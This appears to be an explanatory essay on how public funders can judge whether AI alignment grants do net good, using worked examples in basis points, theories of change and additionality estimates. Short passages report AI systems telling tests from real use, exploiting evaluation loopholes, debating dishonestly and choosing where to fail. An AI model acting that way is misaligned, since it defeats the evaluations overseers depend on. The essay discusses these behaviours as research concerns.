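# How public-interest institutions can assess whether AI alignment work does more good than harm

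## What it means for alignment work to be beneficial on net

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. Most of it is technical research, for instance on how to train a system to follow instructions or check that it behaves the same when nobody is watching. Institutions that want more of this research pay for it through alignment interventions such as grant programmes, in-house teams, prizes and training schemes.

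Some funders of alignment work are AI companies. Others are government institutes, research councils and foundations, which spend public or charitable money. Funders of all three kinds back The Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million. Foundations also issue their own calls for research. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, for example, invited proposals for new ways to find inputs that get a language model to do what its developers tried to prevent.

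A list of inputs that make an AI system misbehave can help a developer repair it, but can also help someone else attack it. So a funder's good intentions don't settle whether the work does more good than harm. Alignment work can also do harm in less obvious ways. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) tries to calculate how much good one more safety researcher does, but leaves out the chance that the researcher does harm. Michael Dickens, who builds cost-effectiveness models, replied that this was the biggest omission. He believes that much past safety research made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, added that even worthless work does damage because it draws attention away from better work.

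Neither man offered a measurement, but people who include the possibility of harm in a model tend not to find it negligible. Mo Putera, another commenter in the same discussion, reported the default settings for a small alignment project in a model by Rethink Priorities, a research group. They give the project a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it has one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. That is roughly a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of making things worse. The settings are assumptions, and users can change them.

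### The terms, worked through on an invented programme

Suppose a public funder is considering a five-year, £20 million research programme on methods that make AI systems follow instructions more reliably. The programme and all its numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. The funder worries about a catastrophe, which it defines as an event caused by AI that kills one in every hundred people, both in Britain and everywhere else.

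The baseline is the risk of catastrophe expected without the programme, for example 5% over ten years. One programme will change that figure very little, so a convenient unit is the basis point, which is one hundredth of a percentage point. A 5% risk is 500 basis points.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the programme, and it covers more than the level of risk. For example, if a foundation would have hired the same researchers a year later, the counterfactual is the same research done a year later.

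Expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The applicants estimate a 50% chance of finding a method that cuts the risk by 4 basis points and a 50% chance of finding nothing useful, so the expected cut is 2 basis points.

The net effect is the change in risk that the programme causes, with its harmful effects subtracted from its helpful ones. Suppose the assessor thinks that the applicants have overlooked a 10% chance that the work backfires and adds 5 basis points (which leaves a 40% chance of nothing). Then the expected net effect is:

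(0.5 × 4) − (0.1 × 5) = 1.5 basis points of risk removed

The risk falls from 500 basis points to 498.5. On these numbers the programme is beneficial on net, even though it has a one-in-ten chance of doing harm.

The result depends on an honest baseline. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK Treasury's guidance on appraising spending proposals, warns officials that exaggerating the risks of carrying on as before will make government action look better than it is. It also tells them to show costs and benefits in absolute terms, rather than setting the baseline to zero and reporting only the difference. For the invented programme, that means reporting the 500 and the 498.5 along with the 1.5, so readers can see how small the change is and how much of the risk remains.

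### Four choices to make first

Before doing this arithmetic, an institution has to decide what to compare the programme with. UK government guidance asks for a shortlist of about five options. One is always business as usual, in which companies, charities and other public bodies go on pursuing their aims with the budgets they have. The rest usually include the minimum that would meet the objective, and more and less ambitious versions of the favoured plan. An alignment funder should add a different use of the same money. If £20 million spent on a team that tests finished systems before release would remove 3 basis points, the research programme is the wrong choice even though it beats doing nothing.

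The choice of comparison can change what an analysis is useful for. Hazem compared a career in AI safety with donations to the charities recommended by GiveWell, an evaluator that publishes estimates of what it costs to save a life. Dickens thought a comparison with other work on long-term risks would be more useful, because someone who cares mainly about the long-term future was unlikely to choose the GiveWell charities anyway.

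Then there is the outcome. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (loss of human control among them) and systemic effects such as those on jobs. They also point to benefits in healthcare, research and education. An intervention can move several of these at once, in different directions. Here is the invented programme again, with two more invented outcomes:

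| Outcome | Without the programme | With the programme | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe over ten years | 500 basis points | 498.5 basis points | Better |
| UK losses to AI-assisted fraud, per year | £1,000m | £1,020m | Worse |
| Value of AI-assisted diagnosis in UK hospitals, per year | £400m | £430m | Better |

The fraud losses rise because a system that follows instructions more reliably also does so for a fraudster. The hospitals gain because they can trust the system sooner. A body responsible for catastrophic risk would fund this programme and one responsible for fraud would object to it, even if both used the same correct figures. The effect in the third row could also reverse. If the research revealed a flaw that led developers to hold a system back for a year, the harm to patients who went without it would count against the research.

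UK government guidance encourages assessors to value effects in pounds and add them up where feasible, but it treats some effects, such as those on national security, as generally impossible to price. For benefits of that kind, it recommends cost-effectiveness analysis, which puts only the costs into money. An assessor of alignment work can do the same, with catastrophe risk as the main outcome and the other rows reported beside it.

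The assessment period matters because the effects of research appear at different times. If a programme's methods help companies to sell more capable systems in year two, but do not protect people from dangerous ones until year eight, a five-year assessment will include only the harm. The UK government's guidance sets a standard period of ten years for proposals other than infrastructure, refurbishment and regulation. It says that research projects may have significant effects beyond 60 years, and that officials should agree a suitable period with the Treasury in such cases.

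Finally, the assessment depends on whose lives the funder counts. The same guidance limits the count to UK residents, with a few exceptions such as overseas aid. In a UK population of 70 million, the funder's catastrophe would kill 700,000 people, so reducing its probability by 1.5 basis points saves 105 lives in expectation, at about £190,000 each. If the funder counts all eight billion people in the world, the same programme saves 12,000 lives in expectation, at about £1,700 each.

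Published estimates differ in whether they count future generations. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whose work Gilson (2026) describes, asked how much the United States should spend on reducing AI's existential risk. Using standard cost-benefit methods, he arrived at between 1% and 8% of GDP a year, or roughly $290 billion to $1.5 trillion, according to the summary in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025). His estimate values American lives and does not depend on counting future generations. Hazem counted them and estimated that about 90 billion people are at stake, after discounting for the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause. Jones's figure estimates a worthwhile budget, though, and does not help a funder tell a good programme from a harmful one.

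### Why ordinary programme evaluation fits badly

Governments already have methods for finding out whether a programme worked. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book*, the UK guide to evaluation, describes three kinds of study: a process evaluation of whether delivery went to plan, an impact evaluation of what changed and how much of the change the programme caused, and a value-for-money evaluation that compares benefits with costs. A randomised trial is the clearest way to measure impact. For example, a job-training scheme can admit half its applicants by lottery and compare their employment a year later with that of those it turned away.

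An alignment funder cannot directly measure how much a programme reduces the risk of catastrophe, because no such catastrophe has ever occurred and there is only one world in which to run the programme. Consider a hypothetical programme that lowers the risk over ten years from 5% to 4.985%. Even if the funder could copy the world and run the programme in half the copies, it would need about 33 million worlds in each half to detect that drop by the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect). Ten years without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence that the programme worked, since that outcome is 95% likely without the programme and 95.015% likely with it.

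Some of the usual evaluation methods still work for alignment research. A funder can check whether researchers delivered what they promised and whether developers adopted it. It could also choose between equally good applicants by lottery and compare what the funded and unfunded applicants publish, though this would show only the effect on research output, not the effect on risk. The May 2026 edition of the UK government's *Magenta Book* keeps theory-based methods alongside experimental ones. Theory-based methods test the steps by which a programme is supposed to produce its result. They suit alignment better because an assessor can look for evidence on each step without waiting for the final outcome.

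The AI systems that alignment programmes study, and the tests used to assess them, can change quickly. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A five-year programme that began at the start of that period would have seen this task length triple before its first annual review. Testing also became harder, because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. If a programme measures its success by a safety test score, the same score may be weaker evidence of safety in year five than in year one.

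Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. They may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive data. Experts also disagree about the probabilities, and when the disagreement is severe enough to be called deep uncertainty, expected value is a weak guide to the decision.

### How little public comparison exists

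In September 2025, *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) asked for public estimates of how much a $10 million donation to a given organisation would reduce the risk of extinction from AI, which funders could use in place of their own. Dickens replied that no such evaluator existed. He wrote that nobody could produce those estimates with anything like GiveWell's rigour, and that rough ones would depend on made-up inputs that readers would dispute and that would strongly affect the result. He still thought people should try. The only effort he knew of was a set of models that Nuño Sempere built in 2021.

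Other replies explained the gap. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and previously at GiveWell, pointed out that one study GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, while a line of alignment research can go in and out of fashion within a few years. Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding small projects, noted that the large funders have little reason to publish their analyses and that criticism is awkward in a small field. Some private estimates exist, and Longview Philanthropy uses them when it advises donors who give more than $100,000 a year. The donation platform Giving What We Can tells the public that the research centre GovAI works on a high-impact cause and takes a reasonably promising approach, but that the platform has no further information on its cost-effectiveness.

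A few attempts have appeared since. A week after the question, Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, ranked video channels by minutes watched per dollar, weighted for the quality of the audience and the message. They chose video because the data were easiest to get. Trazzi, who makes such videos himself, disputed their cost figures, viewing data and weights, and recalculated one of his own scores as 389 instead of 18. Estimates of catastrophe risk will be no easier to agree on than these scores, which differed by a factor of more than twenty even though they were based on viewing time, which can be counted. By April 2026 Manifund had neither published nor planned any more such estimates.

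Hazem's calculation, from that same month, valued a safety career at about $5.1 million a year in GiveWell donations. It assumes that each doubling of research effort cuts the risk by 5%, an unmeasured figure taken from a forum comment. In May a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the calculation gave the group's estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe as 0.75%, when its actual 2022 estimate was 25%. Hazem acknowledged the error and now endorses the piece only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. In July 2026 NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, posted some old work on how cheap a reduction in risk must be to deserve funding, and doubted that he would think the work worth the effort today.

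Another approach is to publish opinions instead of estimates. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) described a public database of funding opportunities where experienced reviewers post and explain their top picks. Brooks conceded that poor reviews could steer money towards projects that do net harm.

FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, published in August 2026, comes closest to comparing real proposals. The company ran its AI forecaster on 18 AI safety proposals, covering advocacy and journalism as well as technical research, at three levels of funding each. The forecaster estimated the probability that, by the end of 2028, some outside body would take a costly and documented step that relied on the work. For Transluce, a lab that builds tools for examining AI systems, the probability rose from 21% with no donation to 31% with the full $1.96 million.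 For Timaeus, a research group, it rose from 46% to 49%. The success test differs between proposals, so the gains can't be used to rank them, and the employee who presented the results in *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* disclosed the company's interest in the tool. FutureSearch chose to forecast uptake because impact is hard to measure. But a developer may adopt a method because it makes a system easier to sell, and the forecast would then count the outcome Dickens was worried about as a success.

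## Writing down how the work is supposed to reduce risk

FutureSearch forecast whether some outside body would rely on a piece of research. Several more steps must follow before that reliance lowers the risk of catastrophe, and an assessor needs to write them down. Assessors usually do this with a theory of change, which sets out the chain of steps from an activity to its intended outcome and the assumption behind each step.

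HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* sets out the standard form. Inputs (money and activities) lead to outputs (whatever the programme delivers), then to outcomes (early and medium-term results) and finally to impact (long-term results). The form also includes the assumptions that link these stages, about who will take up the work, how their behaviour will change, and what benefits and unintended effects will follow.

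*Developing a Theory of Change*, a set of training slides from the Evaluation Task Force, lets civil servants practise on a scheme that uses text messages to lower blood pressure. In one exercise, they imagine that a network failure means only 5% of the people in the study get a text. Even if the texts work, they can't lower the blood pressure of people who never receive them. In another exercise, the trainees have no blood pressure readings or attendance records and have to think of other things to measure, as an alignment funder always has to.

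### Working back from the harm

TASO's *Theory of Change*, guidance from a British centre for evidence on access to higher education, says there is no set way to build the chain, but people often start with the long-term change they want. For alignment work, that means starting with the harm the work is meant to reduce. An author who starts with the research can connect almost any project to safer AI by adding more steps.

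The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) leads The Alignment Project. In a May 2025 research agenda, its alignment team argued that researchers find it hard to tell which problems are most critical. The team said researchers therefore concentrate on problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter more overall.

*Big Picture AI Safety*, which interviewed 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, used a question that helps here. It asked them to imagine that AI would have caused an existential catastrophe if nobody had worked on safety, but that people did work on it and prevented the catastrophe. What did those people do?

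An assessor can ask this about a single programme. Describe the catastrophe, then ask what would have to happen just before someone averts it, and just before that, until the answer is something a grant can pay for. Then write down the assumption under each link, who must act for it to hold, and what observation would show that it has broken. Here is the result for the invented £20 million programme:

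| Link, working backwards | Assumption | Who must act | What would show the link broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method prevents a catastrophe | It still works on the most capable systems, and some catastrophes would start with a system that ignored its instructions | The companies that run those systems | In tests, a highly capable system trained with the method still ignores instructions |
| Developers adopt the method in time | It is cheap enough for them to use before they train the systems that matter | The staff who decide how each developer trains its next system | No developer has tried a prototype by the end of year two |
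| Researchers find a usable method | £20 million and five years are enough | The grant holders | By the end of year three, no method beats existing training when another team repeats the experiment |

Naming who must act shows how little of the chain the funder controls. The funder has a contract with the grant holders and can stop paying them, but it has no similar power over a developer. The developer would bear the cost of changing how it trains its systems, while everyone would share the benefit of the lower risk.

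The observations have to be ones that could turn up while the funder can still change course.

HM Treasury also wants evaluators to record how strong the evidence is for each assumption. It suggests exploring the negative programme theory, meaning all the reasons the steps might not happen. At a minimum, evaluators should test the chain with the people involved. For the invented programme, they would show the adoption link to engineers who train AI systems. One engineer might point out that her company settles its training methods six months before a run begins, so a method that arrives after that is too late for that system.

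### Putting numbers on the links

The applicants originally put the programme's benefit at 2 basis points. They reached it in one jump, from a 50% chance of finding a method that would cut the risk by 4. Now the assessor goes through the chain link by link, still with invented figures. The chance that researchers find a usable method is 0.2. If they find one, the chance that developers adopt it in time is 0.4. If developers adopt it, the chance that it works on the systems that matter is 0.25. The chance of all this happening is:

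0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.02

Success would remove 10% of the 5% baseline risk, or 50 basis points out of 500. The expected reduction is therefore:

0.02 × 50 = 1 basis point

That is a gross figure, with nothing taken off for harmful side effects or for research that someone else would have paid for anyway. It replaces the applicants' 2 basis points. If a usable method is found, the assessor expects it to cut the risk by 5 basis points (0.4 × 0.25 × 50), slightly more than the applicants' 4. The assessor and the applicants disagree mainly about the chance of finding a method, so they should look for more evidence on that.

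The number of links is a choice that affects the estimate. Suppose a careful colleague splits adoption into five steps: a developer hears of the method, tests it, accepts the cost, builds it into the next training run, and keeps it there when the schedule slips. A probability of 0.7 for each step sounds generous, but the five multiply to 0.17, which lowers the estimate for the whole programme from 1 basis point to 0.42 without any new evidence. Each step would need a probability of about 0.83 to match the original 0.4.

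Figures that high may well be right, because a company that has already tested a method and accepted its cost will probably use it. An assessor who splits a link should multiply the pieces together and compare the result with a direct estimate of the whole link.

A single line of steps can also leave out other routes to the same result. Developers who would not choose to adopt the method might do so if a regulator required it. If regulation led to adoption in a fifth of the cases where developers would otherwise not adopt it, the chance of adoption would rise from 0.4 to 0.52 and the benefit from 1 to 1.3 basis points.

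The multiplication is only correct if each probability assumes that the earlier links have held. When an assessor asks three experts three separate questions and multiplies the answers, anything that affects several links at once drops out. The pace of AI progress is an obvious candidate. Suppose slow and fast progress are equally likely:

| | Slow progress | Fast progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
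| Researchers find a usable method | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Developers adopt it in time | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| It works on the systems that matter | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| All of these happen | 0.072 | 0.002 | 0.037 |

The separate links still average 0.2, 0.4 and 0.25. But the average chance of complete success rises from 0.02 to 0.037, because the favourable conditions occur together when progress is slow. The benefit would then be 1.85 basis points.

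Dependence can also lower the figure. If the baseline risk is 2% when progress is slow and 8% when it is fast (still 5% on average), the programme succeeds mostly when there is least risk to remove, and the benefit is only 0.8 basis points.

To fix this, the assessor should ask "If a developer has already adopted the method, how likely is it to work on the systems that matter?" instead of "How likely is the method to work on the systems that matter?" The assessor should also ask how much risk there would be to remove in cases where every step in the chain holds. The assessor in the invented example worded the questions this way, so the estimate stays at 1 basis point.

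### Interpretability, training methods and theory

Plans for how alignment research will reduce risk tend to fail at different steps for different kinds of research. Interpretability research, which tries to work out from the inside of an AI system why it behaves as it does, was among the directions that most excited the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*. In a 2024 discussion of how to argue that a system is safe, AISI distinguished between using interpretability to detect misalignment and using it to remove misalignment.

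Detection reduces risk only if researchers build a tool that can find a dangerous goal in a new system, and the developer then delays or retrains the system because of what the tool found. AISI thinks it is unclear whether the most popular form of interpretability will scale to a sufficient understanding of advanced models. Even if it does, the developer would have to hold back a product that was otherwise ready to sell, perhaps because of a result that its own managers don't fully understand.

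Developers apply training methods earlier, while they are still shaping the system. According to AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, the hard part is rewarding the right behaviour on tasks that people cannot efficiently judge. One proposal is debate, in which developers train a system through a game that honest and accurate answers are supposed to win.

AISI's agenda breaks the case for debate into four claims that a developer would have to defend:

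1. The systems have learned to play the game well.
2. The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
3. The systems behave much the same way after release.
4. Being right most of the time is safe enough.

The claim about rewards has a known flaw. In some versions of the game, a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that an honest one would need an impractically long time to refute. Even if researchers fix this, a developer still has to adopt the method before training the system. Developers will more readily adopt a method that also improves their product.

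Theoretical work is the furthest from practical use. AISI wants proofs that a training process with enough resources will produce a system with some stated property, such as honesty, but says it is far from being able to build a safety argument on them. Even with a proof, someone would have to find an efficient way to carry out the process and test it on real models before a developer could use it. The proof may also leave some risk, because it would usually allow for a small share of failures. Standard learning theory treats these failures as random, but a sufficiently advanced system might choose where to fail.

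OpenAI, one of The Alignment Project's corporate funders, argues that such work is still worth funding because today's main methods may not scale, and independent foundational research would then be especially important. An assessor who accepts this should estimate the chain for the case where those methods don't scale, because the theory adds little if they are good enough, even when every link holds.

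All these chains need a developer to act in time, which is usually their weakest step, though not necessarily the least likely one. The invented programme's probability of adoption is 0.4, higher than its other two probabilities, but it is the one the funder can do least to change and the assessor has least evidence for. AISI's agenda includes engineering work to make methods cheap, which should help. Its list of open problems otherwise covers theory and experiments, and doesn't address how a finished method gets into a company's training process.

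### How the Alignment Project chose its first grants

AISI's *Our priority research areas* requires every project in the Alignment Project to address either how to stop AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when they attempt them, or how to design systems that don't attempt them.

AISI announced the first grants in February 2026. It had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, with £27 million available.

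Applicants had to pass all five criteria, as AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) makes clear. The wording is in AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, and each criterion covers only part of a theory of change:

| Criterion | What applicants had to show | Part of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | A well-defined problem that fits the programme's aims | The harm |
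| Feasibility | A realistic plan that considers potential risks and how to mitigate them | The research |
| Innovation | A new approach that goes beyond incremental improvement | The research |
| Actionability | Clear outputs, a route to the people who could use them, and attention to what industry or regulators need | Adoption |
| Capacity | A team and budget likely to deliver | The research |

Most of this tests whether the research will succeed. Only actionability addresses whether anyone will adopt the findings, and a plan to share them with developers is much weaker evidence of that than a developer's agreement to try them.

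Each shortlisted team then worked with a Research Sponsor from AISI to refine its theory of change, plan and budget. This stage was planned to last four weeks. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals afterwards.

None of the five criteria covers the harm a project might do by succeeding. The "potential risks" under feasibility are risks to the project's own delivery. This gap matters for one of the three projects that AISI chose to illustrate the portfolio, in which Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford want to make AI training more predictable, and so easier to steer towards safe results. They will also test whether a technical change inside the model can make training converge faster and improve performance, which would help anyone building more capable systems. The project may still be well worth funding, but the published criteria did not require anyone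 to weigh these two effects against each other. Individual funders in the coalition could apply their own criteria, so some may have weighed them anyway.

Other funders do ask about possible harms. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Assessment Criteria* include whether a project might have harmful consequences, such as contributing to more dangerous systems, and whether very similar work would happen soon anyway. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund tries to screen out grants with a high enough chance of doing serious harm, and its *Our grantmaking process* lists work that significantly speeds up AI progress as a particular concern.

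AISI could add a similar criterion, or have applicants fill in an x-risk sheet, a form on which researchers describe how their work might affect catastrophic risk. It would probably have to introduce either one in a different scheme first. AISI had planned another round of the fund for summer 2026, but the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, now says that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely and that AISI will offer other academic grants instead.

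AISI's *How to apply* requires grant holders to submit a final report on their findings, deliverables and overall impact. But AISI recommended that projects last four to six months, so many of these reports will be written too early for anyone to know whether a developer adopted the work.

### Chains written to fit a decision

A funder that already wants to support a project can nearly always write a chain that ends in lower risk. Putting numbers on the chain doesn't prevent this. Raising each of the invented programme's probabilities by a quarter, to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.31, nearly doubles the benefit, to 1.95 basis points, yet few readers would object to any one of the changes. A handful of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought that people in the field already spend too much time on theories of impact.

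The same suspicion applies to AISI's process, because the funder's staff helped applicants improve the theories of change that its reviewers then read. AISI saw part of the problem and kept Research Sponsors off the final panel "to avoid advocacy bias". But under its published rules, the sponsors also reviewed the initial applications, so they had a say in who reached the shortlist. Their help did not guarantee a grant, since 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals are not among the 60 funded. We can't tell from these totals whether any of the 41 failed because of a weak theory of change.

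All this is a good reason to distrust a chain written after the decision, or one that no observation could count against, but it is a weaker reason to stop using chains. A funder that writes nothing down still has some story about how the money will help, but outsiders can't check it.

The assessor can also make rationalising harder by finishing and dating the chain before the funder decides, and by having someone with no stake in the grant write the negative programme theory. HM Treasury expects a theory of change to keep developing as evidence comes in. The UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) describes the new edition as a move from measuring what happened to learning how to improve in real time. Constant revision makes it easy to quietly drop a link that has failed, so the assessor should keep every dated version.

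Agreeing in advance how bad news will change the estimate and the funding helps most. Before the first payment on the invented programme, the assessor records that the estimated chance of adoption will drop from 0.4 to 0.1 if no developer has tried a prototype by the end of year two. That would cut the gross benefit from 1 basis point to 0.25, and the funder agrees to reconsider the remaining money in that case.

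## Estimating what would have happened without the funding

The invented programme's gross benefit of 1 basis point still includes whatever would have happened anyway. To take that out, an assessor needs the programme's additionality, which is the share of the result that would not have happened without the money. A single guess at that share is hard to argue with, so it helps to break it into four questions:

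- Would someone else have paid these researchers to do the same work?
- If not, would other researchers have found the same result?
- How much later would they have found it?
- What would the people and the computing power have been doing instead?

Suppose a foundation would have funded the same team if the government had not. The research would happen either way, so the effect of the government's £20 million depends on what the foundation does with the money it saves. If the foundation spends it on equally good alignment work, the public money indirectly does as much good as the gross figure suggests. If the foundation gives it to an art museum, the public money adds no alignment work. A funder can often find out which is more likely by asking applicants where else they have applied, then asking those funders what they would do.

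Whether other researchers would have found a result without the funding depends on its replaceability, or how easily they could have produced it. Many teams work on problems that have public benchmarks and lead to quick publications, while few attempt an unfashionable proof. The assessor should estimate replaceability assuming the programme succeeds, because the discoveries it is most likely to make are the easy ones, which other teams are also most likely to make without it.

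Funded projects draw people and computers away from other uses. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might have done otherwise, and allowed more than one answer. About 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% independent alignment research with a mentor, 21% a job at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% taking classes. For those who would have done alignment research anyway, the fellowship's contribution is only the difference between that research and the research they did at MATS.

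### Time gained

Research results rarely depend on a single team, so a result would often have been reached without the funding, but later. The dispute over who would otherwise have developed RLHF, a way of training AI systems on human ratings, is partly about how much later that would have been. A yes-or-no estimate ignores the delay and gives the programme either full credit or none.

In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes answered a survey that asked whether their publications would have happened without the fellowship and whether it had sped them up. MATS reported that 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. It also reported that 10% said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. The founders of Timaeus thought that something like their research agenda would probably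 have existed anyway, but that MATS had accelerated it by more than a year. By contrast, one alumnus said that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, would not exist without MATS.

Time gained can be converted into risk. In the invented programme, a successful method removes 50 basis points. Suppose that developers start using it at the end of year five and that it removes 10 basis points in each of the next five years. If another team's version would have come into use two and a half years later, the programme deserves credit for only those two and a half years:

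2.5 × 10 = 25 basis points, or half of the 50

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the risk is spread evenly. If nearly all the risk falls in year ten, either version would be ready in time and the head start is worth nothing. If it falls in year six, the head start is worth the full 50. So the assessor needs to estimate when the dangerous systems will arrive as well as when the research will.

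### Counting research-years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and runs programmes to bring people into the field, published models in which it tried to express the counterfactual as a formula. Their unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, working at peak productivity on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them).

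CAIS counted a professor's year as worth 10 scientist-years, and a year from an engineer or a PhD student as worth 0.1. It rated research on trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, as 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and gave some other topics a weight of zero. It also reduced the value of research by 20% for each year of delay.

For one participant, the calculation multiplies each year's hours worked, relevance, productivity, time discount and chance of still working in AI, adds up the results over 60 years, and multiplies the total by factors for type of researcher and ability. The modellers did this with and without the programme, multiplied the difference by the number of participants, and divided by the cost in millions of dollars.

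Their simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years, on adversarial robustness with the programme and on something irrelevant without it:

0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs each, or 11.6 for all ten

That is 58 QARYs per $1 million. The example leaves out the time discount, which would cut this figure to about 3 because the work starts two years from now and continues for decades.

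These were the estimates for real programmes, together with the two direct grants that CAIS used as a yardstick:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days, for high-school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| PhD student, funded for five years (hypothetical) | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
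| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research scientist, funded for one year (hypothetical) | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 6,000. Most of that difference comes from the cost per participant, which was about $15 at the social and $200 at the workshop. The figures for Atlas imply something like $80,000. Conference guests also include professors, who count as ten scientists each. Timing lowers the estimate most for Atlas, since its participants were still at school. The model gave Atlas 3,100 QARYs before the adjustments for delay, productivity and people leaving the field, and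 43 afterwards.

CAIS presented the models as a starting point for discussion. It noted that socials are hard to scale up, and it did not conclude that everyone should hold them. Most of the inputs were second-hand guesses, made after brief thought and then adjusted to be consistent with each other. The modellers had not checked the Atlas figures with Atlas's main organisers, who were too busy.

One reader asked where the estimates of people changing their research topic came from. The modellers replied that they had asked practitioners with direct experience of the programmes what participants worked on before and after, and had combined the answers with CAIS's ratings of the topics. They defended the ranking by saying that this effect differed between programmes by a factor of only about two, while cost per participant differed by a factor of about twenty. The reader was unconvinced because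 the factor of two was itself a guess. If workshops changed a hundred times as many minds as socials, the order would reverse. The modellers agreed that surveying participants before and after would be better. They also estimated that switching between two plausible views about which topics matter could change a programme's result a thousandfold.

### From research-years to risk

A QARY measures research effort, so an assessor still has to estimate how much that effort reduces risk. Suppose the invented programme's £20 million pays for 100 QARYs. Its gross benefit is 1 basis point, so each QARY removes 0.01 basis points of risk. At that rate, the $5,200 social, with its 150 QARYs, would remove 1.5 basis points, more than the whole programme. An assessor who finds this hard to believe has to doubt either the estimate of 150 QARYs or the assumption that every QARY reduces risk equally.

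The second doubt seems at least as reasonable as the first. A hundred people who each spend 1% more of their time on a topic may not produce what one full-time researcher would. The unit also doesn't measure whether the research works or whether a developer uses it, and it doesn't count the work of politicians or lobbyists who might make developers use it. It doesn't subtract harm either, so a year of safety research that helps someone build a more dangerous system still adds to the total.

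The models also compare each participant's career with and without the programme, but don't subtract the career of whoever would otherwise have had the job. That omission matters more now than in 2023 because many more people are applying.

### Evaluations of fellowships since 2023

*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 fellowships and courses and found that none had published a comparison group of any kind. Funders have put at least $70 million into such programmes. Only two of the 17 gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one published a full cost per outcome. Those that discussed what would have happened without the programme relied on asking participants, who may not know. MATS's 78% figure, for example, comes from the 46% of alumni who replied and combines "possibly" and "probably" answers.

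The same survey found that 30% of alumni would have joined MATS for no stipend. Thomas-Walters thinks people this keen would have been the most likely to enter the field on their own. She also argues that a graduate's job enlarges the field only if the graduate would not have entered it otherwise and nobody equally good would have filled the role. Participant surveys at least address the first condition. The second requires asking employers, and none of the 17 programmes had published anything on it.

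The limited evidence suggests that junior researchers are now fairly replaceable. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* supposes 300 to 500 applicants for each position and worries about the many capable people turned away. If that ratio is roughly right, training one more junior researcher will often change who gets a job without changing how much research gets done.

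More than one programme can also claim credit for the same person. Chris Clay collected more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* and found that 21.5% of the fellows had done at least one other fellowship. His preliminary estimate was that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, but he did not determine how many would have done so without a fellowship and asked for help in working it out.

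Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to the audit that his programme mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, so it can succeed even if some of them would have been hired anyway. This is a fair answer, and it makes the programme easier to assess because an evaluator can observe how long someone takes to find a first job.

Someone who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety courses, commented on the audit that a course of 15 people exists mostly for the best three, who may do more good than the other 12 combined. When another commenter raised a similar point about fellowships, Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to find a role in AI safety without one. Counting time lets an assessor compare speeding up a strong participant with bringing in an average one. Suppose the best participant is ten times as productive as an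 average one and the course saves her six months. That gains as much as five years of work from an average researcher who would otherwise have stayed out of the field.

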